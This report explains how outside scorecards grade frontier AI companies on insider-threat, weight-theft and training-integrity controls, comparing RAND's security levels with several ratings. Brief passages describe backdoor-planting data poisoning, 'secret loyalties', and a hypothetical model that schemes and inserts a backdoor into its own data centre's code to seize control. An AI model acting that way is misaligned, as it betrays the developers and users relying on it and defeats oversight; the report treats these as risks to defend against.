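# How external scorecards grade frontier AI companies on insider-threat and training-integrity controls

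## The controls at issue and the scorecards that grade them

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison in which an outside group scores or grades several AI companies by the same stated criteria. Four such scorecards touch on how companies guard their own models: a 2025 scoring of companies' promises to the White House, AI Lab Watch, the ratings of the French nonprofit SaferAI, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. All four cover much more than security, and their security criteria cover much more than threats from a company's own staff.

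An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, executive or contractor, steals, leaks or alters a company's systems. Staff are among the people best placed to steal or alter a model, because firewalls and passwords do little against someone who already has a login. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its study *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic attacks, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort.

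### Theft and tampering

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. Stealing weights is a breach of confidentiality. For example, a researcher with permission to read the weight file might copy it to a private server and pass it to a competitor. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. A stolen copy also runs without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to customers.

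Tampering is a breach of integrity. An engineer who prepares training data might slip in examples that teach the model to write code with a hidden flaw whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The engineer steals nothing, the company releases the model as usual, and the harm reaches users through the company's own product. Training integrity means assurance that nobody has changed a model's data, code, training process or weights secretly or without authorisation.

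Stealing a frontier model's weights means moving terabytes of data, which produces traffic that a security team can watch for or block. Tampering with training, by contrast, can take only a tiny change among thousands of legitimate ones made by colleagues.

Insiders do not always start out hostile. RAND describes how an outside power can bribe or blackmail an employee, or train a candidate who then applies for a job. The recruiter can also use a false identity and a story tailored to the employee's beliefs. For example, a recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to American policy in Central America, and she spied from within US intelligence for well over a decade. Much insider risk involves no malice, only mistakes and poor habits.

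Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy at the company, whom the FBI then arrested.

### The main controls

| Control | What it involves | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | Background checks on new staff, and repeat checks on people with sensitive access | Both |
| Insider-risk programme | Standing procedures for noticing, reporting and investigating worrying behaviour | Both |
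| Limits on access to weights | Few people can reach the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard | Theft |
| Two-person approval of changes to training | Nobody can alter training code, settings or data alone | Tampering |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from and who has changed it since | Tampering |
| Tamper-evident logs | Records of who did what, in a form that nobody can edit or delete unnoticed | Both |
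| Independent checks of the finished model | People outside the training team look for hidden behaviour and unexplained changes | Tampering |

Screening and insider-risk programmes focus on the person, so they help regardless of what that person intends to do. RAND recommends background checks for every employee and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. These programmes also train employees to report concerning behaviour by colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltrating data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

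To limit access, RAND would allow only 20 people to copy the weights and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. Researchers could still experiment by running their own code next to the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out. One suggested cap is a gigabyte a month, at which a single researcher would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part of the file is at least ten times smaller than the whole, which cuts the time to about eight years. Fifty researchers pooling their quotas would need about two months. The cap therefore works well against a lone thief but less well against a group working together. It does nothing against tampering, because it doesn't restrict what people put in.

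RAND asks that at least two people approve updates to sensitive code, and warns that the rule is worthless if people can bypass it with a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. Sensitive code here means code that guards or can access the weights. A change to the training data, or to how a company rewards a model's answers during training, may not involve any of that code. A company could therefore truthfully report two-person approval while letting one person make some changes to training alone.

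Logs deter people who know about them and let investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't directly stop anyone. RAND's most basic version of logging records which account opened the weights and when. Stricter versions use storage that accepts new entries but no edits, and then hardware that rules out editing altogether.

RAND also recommends a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights. The security team frequently compares the software in use with this copy, and a mismatch may mean a breach. RAND notes that companies could extend the method to protect the integrity of the wider system. For a model, this works only after training ends, when a company can store a fingerprint of the weights and use it to detect any later alteration. During training, the weights are supposed to change and there is no reference copy of what they should become,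 so the company has to rely on data provenance, approval of training changes and checks of the finished model.

### RAND's five security levels

Anyone comparing companies needs a common way to describe how strong their security is, and RAND supplied one in the same 2024 study. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a system by the most capable attacker it can probably withstand:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted mass attacks.
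- **SL2:** professionals looking for an easy opening, who put moderate effort into any one target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

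To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a company to get at its model weights. With help from experts, it rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. It then placed each defence in the lowest level at which the matching attack scored above 1, and adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. Each level includes every control from the levels below it.

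RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 in full, with encrypted weights, hardware security keys and outside penetration tests, and still have no adequate defense against a dishonest engineer. RAND put employees and criminal hackers in one class because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but the measures overlap only in part, so a company's claim to withstand criminal hackers does not by itself establish SL3.

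The insider controls are stricter at higher security levels. At SL4, a change to the software that guards the weights must wait, for example for 24 hours, so that several people can see and block it. Staff also get instructions on how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. At SL5, nobody, however senior or trusted, may work with the system alone. The threat of an employee acting for a foreign intelligence service falls under these upper levels, because a state runs the operation.

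A level on this scale is looser than a certificate, since RAND describes the lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of its experts held that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Nobody could reach SL5 when the study appeared. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to help companies reach that level by 2028 or 2029, beginning with the buildings, hardware and workforce that take years to plan.

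The scale has another limit that is important for judging scorecards. RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It called the integrity of models important but left it out of scope, and it left the poisoning of training data off its list of attacks because poisoning is less likely to form part of a theft. Some of the measures, such as uneditable logs and two-person approval of code, would also hinder a saboteur, but an SL3 rating describes only protection against an insider who wants to steal the weights and doesn't cover one who wants to change them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also deals with confidentiality, adapting the five-level scheme to research know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

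### The four scorecards

Academic researchers published their scoring of the White House commitments in 2025. It covers the 16 companies that signed the commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman (2025), who stopped maintaining it in September 2025. It covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. One of its security criteria uses nearly the same words as RAND's definition of SL5.

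SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, released ratings in July 2025 that used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI staff set out their assessment in a paper that December (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. These frameworks are policies on how a company identifies and handles severe risks from its models.

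The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. A panel of seven outside experts graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 2 December 2026, this was still the latest edition listed among the institute's recent projects.

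Grades based on older evidence are less reliable as a guide to companies' current controls. Only the Future of Life Institute's grades use evidence from 2026, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Six companies appear in both AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index. Microsoft appears only in AI Lab Watch, while Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud appear only in the AI Safety Index.

Some rankings with "security" in their titles do not assess insider-threat controls. The AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026 by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests how well released models resist misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI's testers worked out what it would cost an attacker to "jailbreak" each of four leading models, which means getting round its safeguards, reliably enough to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A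 model could rank first even if half the company's staff had permission to copy its weights, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards that the leaderboard tests.

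## Grading companies against their pledge on insider threats

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The third commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* names insider threats outright. Each company promises to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for its proprietary and unreleased model weights, and to treat those weights as core intellectual property. In particular, the company must:

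- limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it;
- establish a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets;
- store the weights and work with them in an appropriately secure environment, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

The stated aim is to stop weights from getting out, and the commitment doesn't mention tampering.

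The promise covers only unreleased weights of models more powerful than the best one the company had already produced. A company that lets anyone download its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, is therefore committed to protecting them only until their release. The White House attached no penalty or monitoring, and it didn't define "robust". It also didn't ask companies to publish how they protect their weights, so a company could keep this promise in full without telling the public anything about those protections.

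### An early scoring in Britain

Researchers first tried this kind of grading in 2023. On 27 October, shortly before the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a list of 42 good practices for frontier AI companies, in nine categories. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list in a rapid review published by a Cambridge research centre. Stein-Perlman, who worked on the review, later built AI Lab Watch.

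Fifteen people scored the companies. A company received two points for a practice if its policy met the government's standard, one if it might have met it and none if it did not. At least two people assigned and checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82 percent of the 84 possible points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75 percent each, OpenAI with 74, Amazon with 58 and Meta with 48.

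The write-up has no separate score for insider threats, but it includes comments on security. The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent but asked for a firmer commitment to measures such as multi-party authorisation, which prevents anyone from accessing model weights without another person's approval. They thought OpenAI's controls were slightly weaker than the other companies'. Meta lost points on securing its weights, which the reviewers linked to its support for releasing models openly.

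The British list also included controls on training data, which the White House commitment leaves out. Anthropic lost most of its points in that category because it apparently thought the government was asking only about users' data. Google DeepMind said its teams must send a request to a dedicated data team before using data for research, including training. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data.

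### How the White House scoring worked

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 signatories on eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs to score. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

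The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as safety frameworks, technical reports and blog posts. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it returned. Where an indicator depended on a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship at the end of 2024. This was o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

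Two of the researchers scored every pair independently, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is roughly midway between chance and complete agreement. About half of the final scores were yeses, so two people answering at random in the same proportion would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. They also refined their tests during scoring as disagreements came up.

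The third commitment became three of the 30 indicators:

| Indicator | What earns the point | What does not | Companies credited on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for weights | Security controls that specifically protect the weights | General good practice in cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threat detection programme | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | A programme that the company only plans, or only sells to customers | Anthropic |
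| Limits on access to weights | Access only for authorised staff who need it for their role | Limits on access to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

To earn the insider-threat point, a company must show that it "implements insider threat detection programs in relation to their models or AI services". This is easier to meet than the pledge, which calls for a robust programme that matches the protection of trade secrets. The test requires only evidence that a programme exists and covers AI.

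Anthropic earned the point through its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Wang and colleagues found that the policy indicated an insider-risk programme as part of the ASL-2 Security Standard, the security requirements Anthropic ties to one of its AI safety levels. A company could earn the same point without disclosing how many staff its programme covers, what behaviour it looks for or whether it has ever caught anyone.

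### What the companies scored

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security. According to the paper's abstract, the 16 companies averaged 17 percent, and eleven scored zero.

The remaining scores can be worked out from these figures. Sixteen companies with three indicators each could earn 48 points, and 16.7 percent of 48 is 8. The three leaders have 6 of those 8 points. If eleven companies have none, the other two must have one point each. The per-company table confirms that they are Google, for limiting access, and Amazon, for its cybersecurity practices.

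The same table and the abstract differ on the score for Palantir, a data-analysis company. The abstract's figures put Palantir among the eleven companies with zero, but the table gives it all three points. Wang and colleagues did not regard Palantir as a developer of frontier models, so they awarded it the points by default. Those points raise the total to 11 of 48, or 22.9 percent, and leave ten companies with zero. The results section uses the 22.9 percent average but still counts eleven zeros.

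The higher average is misleading because it includes points that Palantir received by default, which don't reflect how it protects anything. Without Palantir, the companies earned 8 of a possible 45 points, or 17.8 percent. Of those 15 companies, one had published enough to earn the insider-threat point, compared with three for access limits and four for cybersecurity.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI developers, received all eight points earned on evidence. Meta was the only one of its six members with no points for weight security. The five companies that scored were also among the first seven to sign. Extra time probably doesn't explain much of this, because the September 2023 signatories also had more than 15 months before the scoring cutoff. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices fit the commitments better. Another possible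 explanation is that these companies publish more about what they do.

The insider-threat indicator is worth one point in 30, so it has little effect on the overall ranking. OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83.3 percent, without earning the insider-threat point. Anthropic came second with 80 percent. A reader who saw only the totals would not learn that the researchers had found no evidence of an insider-threat programme at OpenAI.

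Some of the scores also depend on fine judgements. Cohere had stated that only authorised employees who need it for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure, but the scorers refused it the point for limiting access because cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights. They also refused Anthropic the point, because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to weights. Google received the point for limiting access to necessary personnel with a business purpose, although the published justification doesn't mention weights either. If the scorers had read Anthropic's policy as generously, Anthropic would have been the only developer with all three points.

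### What a zero means

A zero in this scoring means that the researchers found no published evidence good enough to earn the point. It does not mean that the company lacks the practice. The 14 companies without the insider-threat point were in quite different positions:

- **No relevant evidence:** the scorers found nothing for Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, OpenAI, Scale AI or Stability AI.
- **No link to the company's AI work:** they found nothing that tied a programme to Amazon's Nova models, Google's Gemini, or Microsoft's Phi models and AI services.
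- **Services for customers:** IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sold related security services but did not clearly state that they applied them to their own AI systems.
- **A stated intention:** Meta had written that it intended to implement insider threat detection, without evidence that it had done so.

A company that sells insider-threat detection probably uses some of it internally. Large technology companies may also have company-wide insider-threat programmes that predate their AI models. The White House wording comes close to encouraging them to rely on these programmes, because it calls for protection consistent with what they already give their trade secrets. A company could keep the pledge by adding its model weights to an existing programme, but it would still score zero unless it published that it had done so.

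Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep its commitments without publishing any evidence. They defend counting only a company's own publications on the grounds that the pledges were public and prominent and that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also gives each company control over its score. Eight signatories had published or otherwise discussed what they were doing about the commitments, which further supports the rule. Seven of them still failed to earn the insider-threat point, so companies did not get zeros simply because they had never addressed the pledges in public. Some of these statements gave very little detail. One that the researchers quote, "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", is close to the wording of the pledge and came with no proof.

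A more serious objection is that publishing security details can help attackers. The researchers accept that complete openness about how a company protects its weights could weaken the protection. But they argue that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure.

This reply is convincing about the existence of a programme. Knowing that Anthropic has one tells a would-be thief very little and might deter some people. But one company's decision to publish doesn't prove that publishing was free of risk, and the argument gets weaker as the details get finer. An insider who knew which downloads trigger an alert, or which systems the security team doesn't monitor, would have a much better chance of escaping notice. Scorers who rely on public documents can reasonably expect a company to confirm that it has a programme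 and describe what it covers, but not to publish everything they would need to judge whether the programme works.

Graders could avoid treating silence as failure by adding a third score for cases with no evidence either way. This would separate Meta's unfulfilled statement of intent from Adobe's lack of any statement. Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no scores lose information, and they published the reason for every score so that others can regrade the companies. Graders could also ask companies directly. Wang and colleagues describe how a journalist at MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories in 2024 and received answers from six. The Cambridge reviewers had a similar advantage, because the companies had written their policies at a government's request. A missing answer is more informative when someone has asked the question, though any answer is still self-reported.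 For future commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they have done about each one.

### Developments since 2024

All these scores are dated. The British review covers policies from October 2023, and the White House scoring excludes anything companies published after 2024. A company that scored zero may since have described an insider-risk programme in detail, and Anthropic may have changed the programme that earned it credit.

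OpenAI reportedly discovered an alleged spy on its staff in 2026, which suggests that it has some way to detect spies. But one case doesn't establish that the company has a standing programme, and a press report would not have counted as evidence under the White House scoring rules.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this access is subject to "insider-risk", confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements. These are conditions for sharing a model with the government, and the provision does not require a developer to set up an insider-risk programme for its own staff or to publish anything about one. Another law firm, Skadden, sees some continuity between the order and the 2023 commitments,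 which were also voluntary (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The companies said they intended to keep those commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

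## AI Lab Watch and its security category

Stein-Perlman, one of the reviewers in the Cambridge review, launched his own scorecard, AI Lab Watch, on 30 April 2024, six months after that review. He listed actions that AI companies could take to make their systems safer and judged how far each company had taken them. In the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he called the project unincorporated and unfunded. When a reader asked what it was for, he replied that he had originally wanted it to get attention. Some weeks before the launch he realised it wasn't on track to do so, and he went ahead largely to get feedback on whether to continue.

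Stein-Perlman continued the project and replaced the site with a new version in 2025. He wrote in the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, that he had redone the content from scratch. He stopped maintaining the new version that September, leaving a note that he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

AI Lab Watch is therefore a historical record. The scores below are from 13 July 2025, nearly seventeen months ago, and reflect what companies had made public by then.

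### How the scores add up

The 2025 version has seven categories, each made up of individual criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted both the categories and the criteria by two things: how important he thought they currently were for safety, and how much the criteria could reveal about a company. These are the weights and the scores of the three leading companies, as AI Lab Watch gave them:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
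|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

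Meta scored 5 percent overall, xAI and Microsoft 3 percent each, and DeepSeek 1 percent. All four scored zero for security. "Scheming" here means a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.

The weights reflect both a category's importance and how much outsiders can learn about it, so security's 12 percent weight doesn't measure its importance alone. Misuse prevention has the same weight, though Stein-Perlman wrote in August 2025 that he considered security more important and much harder. The most likely explanation is that outsiders can learn too little about security from public information to justify a larger weight.

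### What the security category demands

To score well on "Prep for extreme security", a company should prepare to protect its model weights and code even from top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. It should be ready "by the time AI massively boosts R&D". This standard is close to RAND's SL5, but it also covers code and sets a deadline.

Stein-Perlman had explained the reasoning in October 2024, in AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*. Once an AI system can greatly accelerate AI research, anyone who steals its weights can use it to accelerate their own. Rivals would soon have more powerful systems, and a company could no longer slow down for safety without losing its lead. He thought such AI could plausibly appear as early as 2027.

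He wanted companies to gain the option of switching to extreme security within about three months. He did not ask them to start working under it straight away, because it is expensive and was not yet necessary. He also set rough limits: $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run, and a 75 percent slowdown in research. If switching would far exceed those limits, the company doesn't really have the option. He advised companies to begin with physical work, such as building or refitting data centres, since AI would later be able to speed up much of the rest.

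At that time Stein-Perlman considered even SL5 a weaker goal than his own, reasonable for the moment but probably not enough once AI could massively accelerate research. The difference may be how certain the protection has to be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly thwart" the top operations, while Stein-Perlman wanted security sufficient to defend against them. By August 2025 he was using SL5 as his target.

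### Insiders and changes to training

The category's description doesn't mention employees or training. Readers had to click through to see the individual criteria, and the description alone doesn't show whether any of them covered either subject.

The security category covers insiders implicitly, since a state can bribe an engineer as well as hack a server. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, explicitly includes insiders in its definition of SL5, which is "cyber, physical, insider, and supply chain security" that can withstand the most capable states. But a company could make progress on data centre construction and encryption without addressing insider threats, and a single security score would not show this.

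Stein-Perlman's October 2024 essay mentions three common insider controls only in a footnote listing "less important or more speculative" actions: upload limits, access controls that require several people, and government help with vetting employees. The main text on security covers the roadmap to extreme security and how much of it a company should publish. He also left research secrets out of his main security goal, partly because guarding them to the same standard would make it much harder for staff to talk to people outside the company, which could hurt their ability to think clearly.

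The category's wording could cover tampering, since protecting code from a state could include stopping the state from altering it. But the argument behind the category is about theft and the spread of stolen models. Stein-Perlman mentioned training integrity in a parenthesis in August 2025, noting that some aspects of security would also help against data poisoning and "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to covertly serve a particular person or group. He presented this as an additional benefit of protecting the weights.

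Where AI Lab Watch addresses sabotage from within, the saboteur is usually an AI. The October essay describes a model that writes code for the data centre it runs in, inserts a backdoor and gains control of every computer there. Under the scheming category, which is worth 21 percent, companies should prepare to catch such behaviour. Reviewing every code change for hidden backdoors would also hinder a dishonest engineer, but nothing in the category indicates that a company would get credit for that.

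### The effect on the totals

Anthropic's 3 percent for security, multiplied by the 12 percent weight, adds 0.36 points to its total of 27. Google DeepMind's 5 percent adds 0.6 points. DeepMind therefore gains 0.24 points on Anthropic in this category but trails it by about six points overall. If the security category were removed and the other weights scaled up to compensate, Anthropic would have 31 percent, DeepMind 23 and OpenAI 20, and the order of all seven companies would stay the same.

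The security category had enough weight to decide first place, but no company scored high enough in it for that to happen. A perfect security score would have raised Anthropic's total from 27 to about 39. It would have raised OpenAI's from 17 to about 29, just above Anthropic's actual total.

Given these figures, insider controls could have contributed at most 0.36 of Anthropic's 27 points and 0.6 of DeepMind's 21 through this category, even if every criterion in it had concerned insiders. Stein-Perlman revised several scores in other categories after July, such as OpenAI's score for misuse prevention, which he raised from 5 to 9 percent. The security scores were still the same when he stopped.

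### Is Google's security better than its score?

Readers questioned the security scores as soon as the first version appeared. One commented on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it, so he asked for suggestions. The reader said, as an example, that Google used physical login keys and other companies didn't even do that reliably, but didn't know what a good checklist would look like.

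Login keys are a good defence against stolen passwords but do little against an employee, who already has a key. A checklist of such visible habits might therefore have raised Google's score without measuring its protection from insiders.

The 2025 version put DeepMind first for security, as the reader would expect, but its lead was only two percentage points, which hardly reflects decades of experience. Microsoft, which also has long experience of running large cloud services, got the same zero as DeepSeek. The scores are so close partly because public evidence is lacking and partly because full marks require readiness for attacks by the most capable states. Against that standard, a company that can keep out organised criminals and one that an amateur could steal from may both score close to zero. Even a company with a sound insider-threat programme could fall far short.

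OpenAI and Microsoft both score zero here, but they were among the leaders on weight security in the White House scoring. The results are compatible because that scoring was based only on published evidence of a control, while Stein-Perlman looked for preparations to withstand a major intelligence agency.

There is a good case for his high bar. If the main danger is that a state steals a model capable of accelerating AI research, a company that can only stop criminals has not dealt with it, and a respectable security score would be falsely reassuring. But the scores are nearly useless for judging which company is better protected against a disgruntled employee today.

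Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that "I endorse the words more than the numbers" and that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls. When he announced the new version, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One reader called it silly to turn guesswork into percentages and asked what a score of 37 or 100 percent meant. Stein-Perlman told another reader that the numbers were informative and much better than nothing. That defence is easier to accept for risk assessment, where the scores run from 0 to 44 percent, than for security, where they span only five points.

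### The critique of August 2025

Stein-Perlman's written comments on security are more informative than his scores. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published on AI Lab Watch on 27 August 2025, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had recently begun to say that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Each company's case for safety now depended partly on stopping extremists from stealing the model weights.

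For this purpose he used a lower bar than in the scorecard. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them. He assessed the four companies as follows:

| Company | Its claim in 2025 | Stein-Perlman's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but with a dubious exception for insiders |
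| OpenAI | It had "sufficiently minimized" the risks; it did not say which attackers it could stop | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Security at SL2 | Credible, but too weak for its current models |
| xAI | Secure against a motivated attacker without state backing | Very implausible, and xAI offered no justification |

OpenAI and xAI both score zero for security on the scorecard. In the table, he guessed a level for OpenAI but disbelieved the level of protection xAI claimed. He remarked that even Google did not claim that much.

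Anthropic's standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, "access to systems that process model weights". Stein-Perlman thought this exception probably excluded many employees. He argued that it also excluded many outside attackers, because they can hack an employee and use that employee's access. This argument is strong where a hijacked account can do everything its owner can, but weaker if the company requires something a remote hacker lacks, such as the employee's presence in a secure room.

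According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic added the exception just before it had to meet the standard, and he presumes it did so because it could not meet the earlier version. With the exception, Anthropic could truthfully report that it met its standard without being able to stop a dishonest engineer who worked with the weights.

In a companion post on AI Lab Watch, he found that the companies' published policies for securing more powerful models generally aimed at SL3 or SL4. OpenAI promised to define a stricter standard later, and its existing one was so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company met it. DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, and it described them as recommendations. Only Anthropic said it ultimately wanted to protect its weights from states, but it had published no detailed plan for doing so, and he doubted it would be ready by 2027.

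He put this down mainly to competition. SL5 would slow a company's research, and he thought that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, because it would fall behind. The scorecard still marks companies down for being far from SL5 because the category is about preparation. He believed that preparing would take at least a couple of years, so a company that waited for its rivals to agree before starting would be too late. If a company couldn't justify an all-out effort to reach SL5, he wanted it to be substantially more secure than its competitors, prepare to demonstrate this, say openly that the race was making security worse, and try to coordinate improvements.

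Stein-Perlman observed that a company cannot simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so each can reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners, which makes coordination harder.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* has since set a stricter standard for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. AI Lab Watch closed without grading this change. DeepMind's standard for misuse risks is still well short of SL5.

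## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI rates each company only on its published safety framework. A company therefore gets no credit for a strong insider-threat programme that its framework doesn't mention, but it does get credit for controls the framework promises, even if it never builds them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues first published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. The paper scores the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

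### How a framework becomes a percentage

The 65 criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which signs of danger would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards.
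- **Risk treatment:** what the safeguards are, and how the company checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational, so a score of 34 percent measures how far a framework is from what they would expect of a mature high-risk industry, not whether it passes or fails.

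One SaferAI researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The White House scoring had a stronger check because two people scored everything independently. SaferAI's reviewers started from a colleague's score and reasoning, which may have influenced them.

Stelling and colleagues describe no step at which companies comment on draft scores. A company can still contest a score afterwards, because the team published its reasons, relevant quotations and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. When xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the project, the team rescored the affected criteria.

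### The containment criteria

SaferAI uses "containment" to mean security measures that control access to a model. Five criteria deal with it directly. Two cover thresholds, which are how strong security must be once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The other three cover the measures a company uses to meet those thresholds. Each weight below is the criterion's own weight multiplied by the weights of the groups it belongs to.

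| Criterion | What the framework should contain | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in words | The security required at each level of dangerous capability | 0.85% |
| Threshold in numbers | The same requirement in measurable terms | 0.85% |
| Defined measures | A precise account of planned or existing measures for every threshold | 2.6% |
| Proof | Evidence, in advance, that the measures will meet the threshold | 1.75% |
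| Outside verification | A structured external check, such as a security audit | None of its own; can replace the combined score for measures and proof |

Together they make up about 6.1 percent of the total score, roughly half the weight AI Lab Watch gave to security.

SaferAI's rule for outside verification partly solves a problem with the White House scoring, where companies could earn points only by publishing evidence. A company that wants to keep its security details private can instead commit to a rigorous outside check. Its verification score counts if it is higher than its combined score for measures and proof. The rule has not yet changed the results for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest verification scores at 25 percent, because both earned 40 percent for measures and proof.

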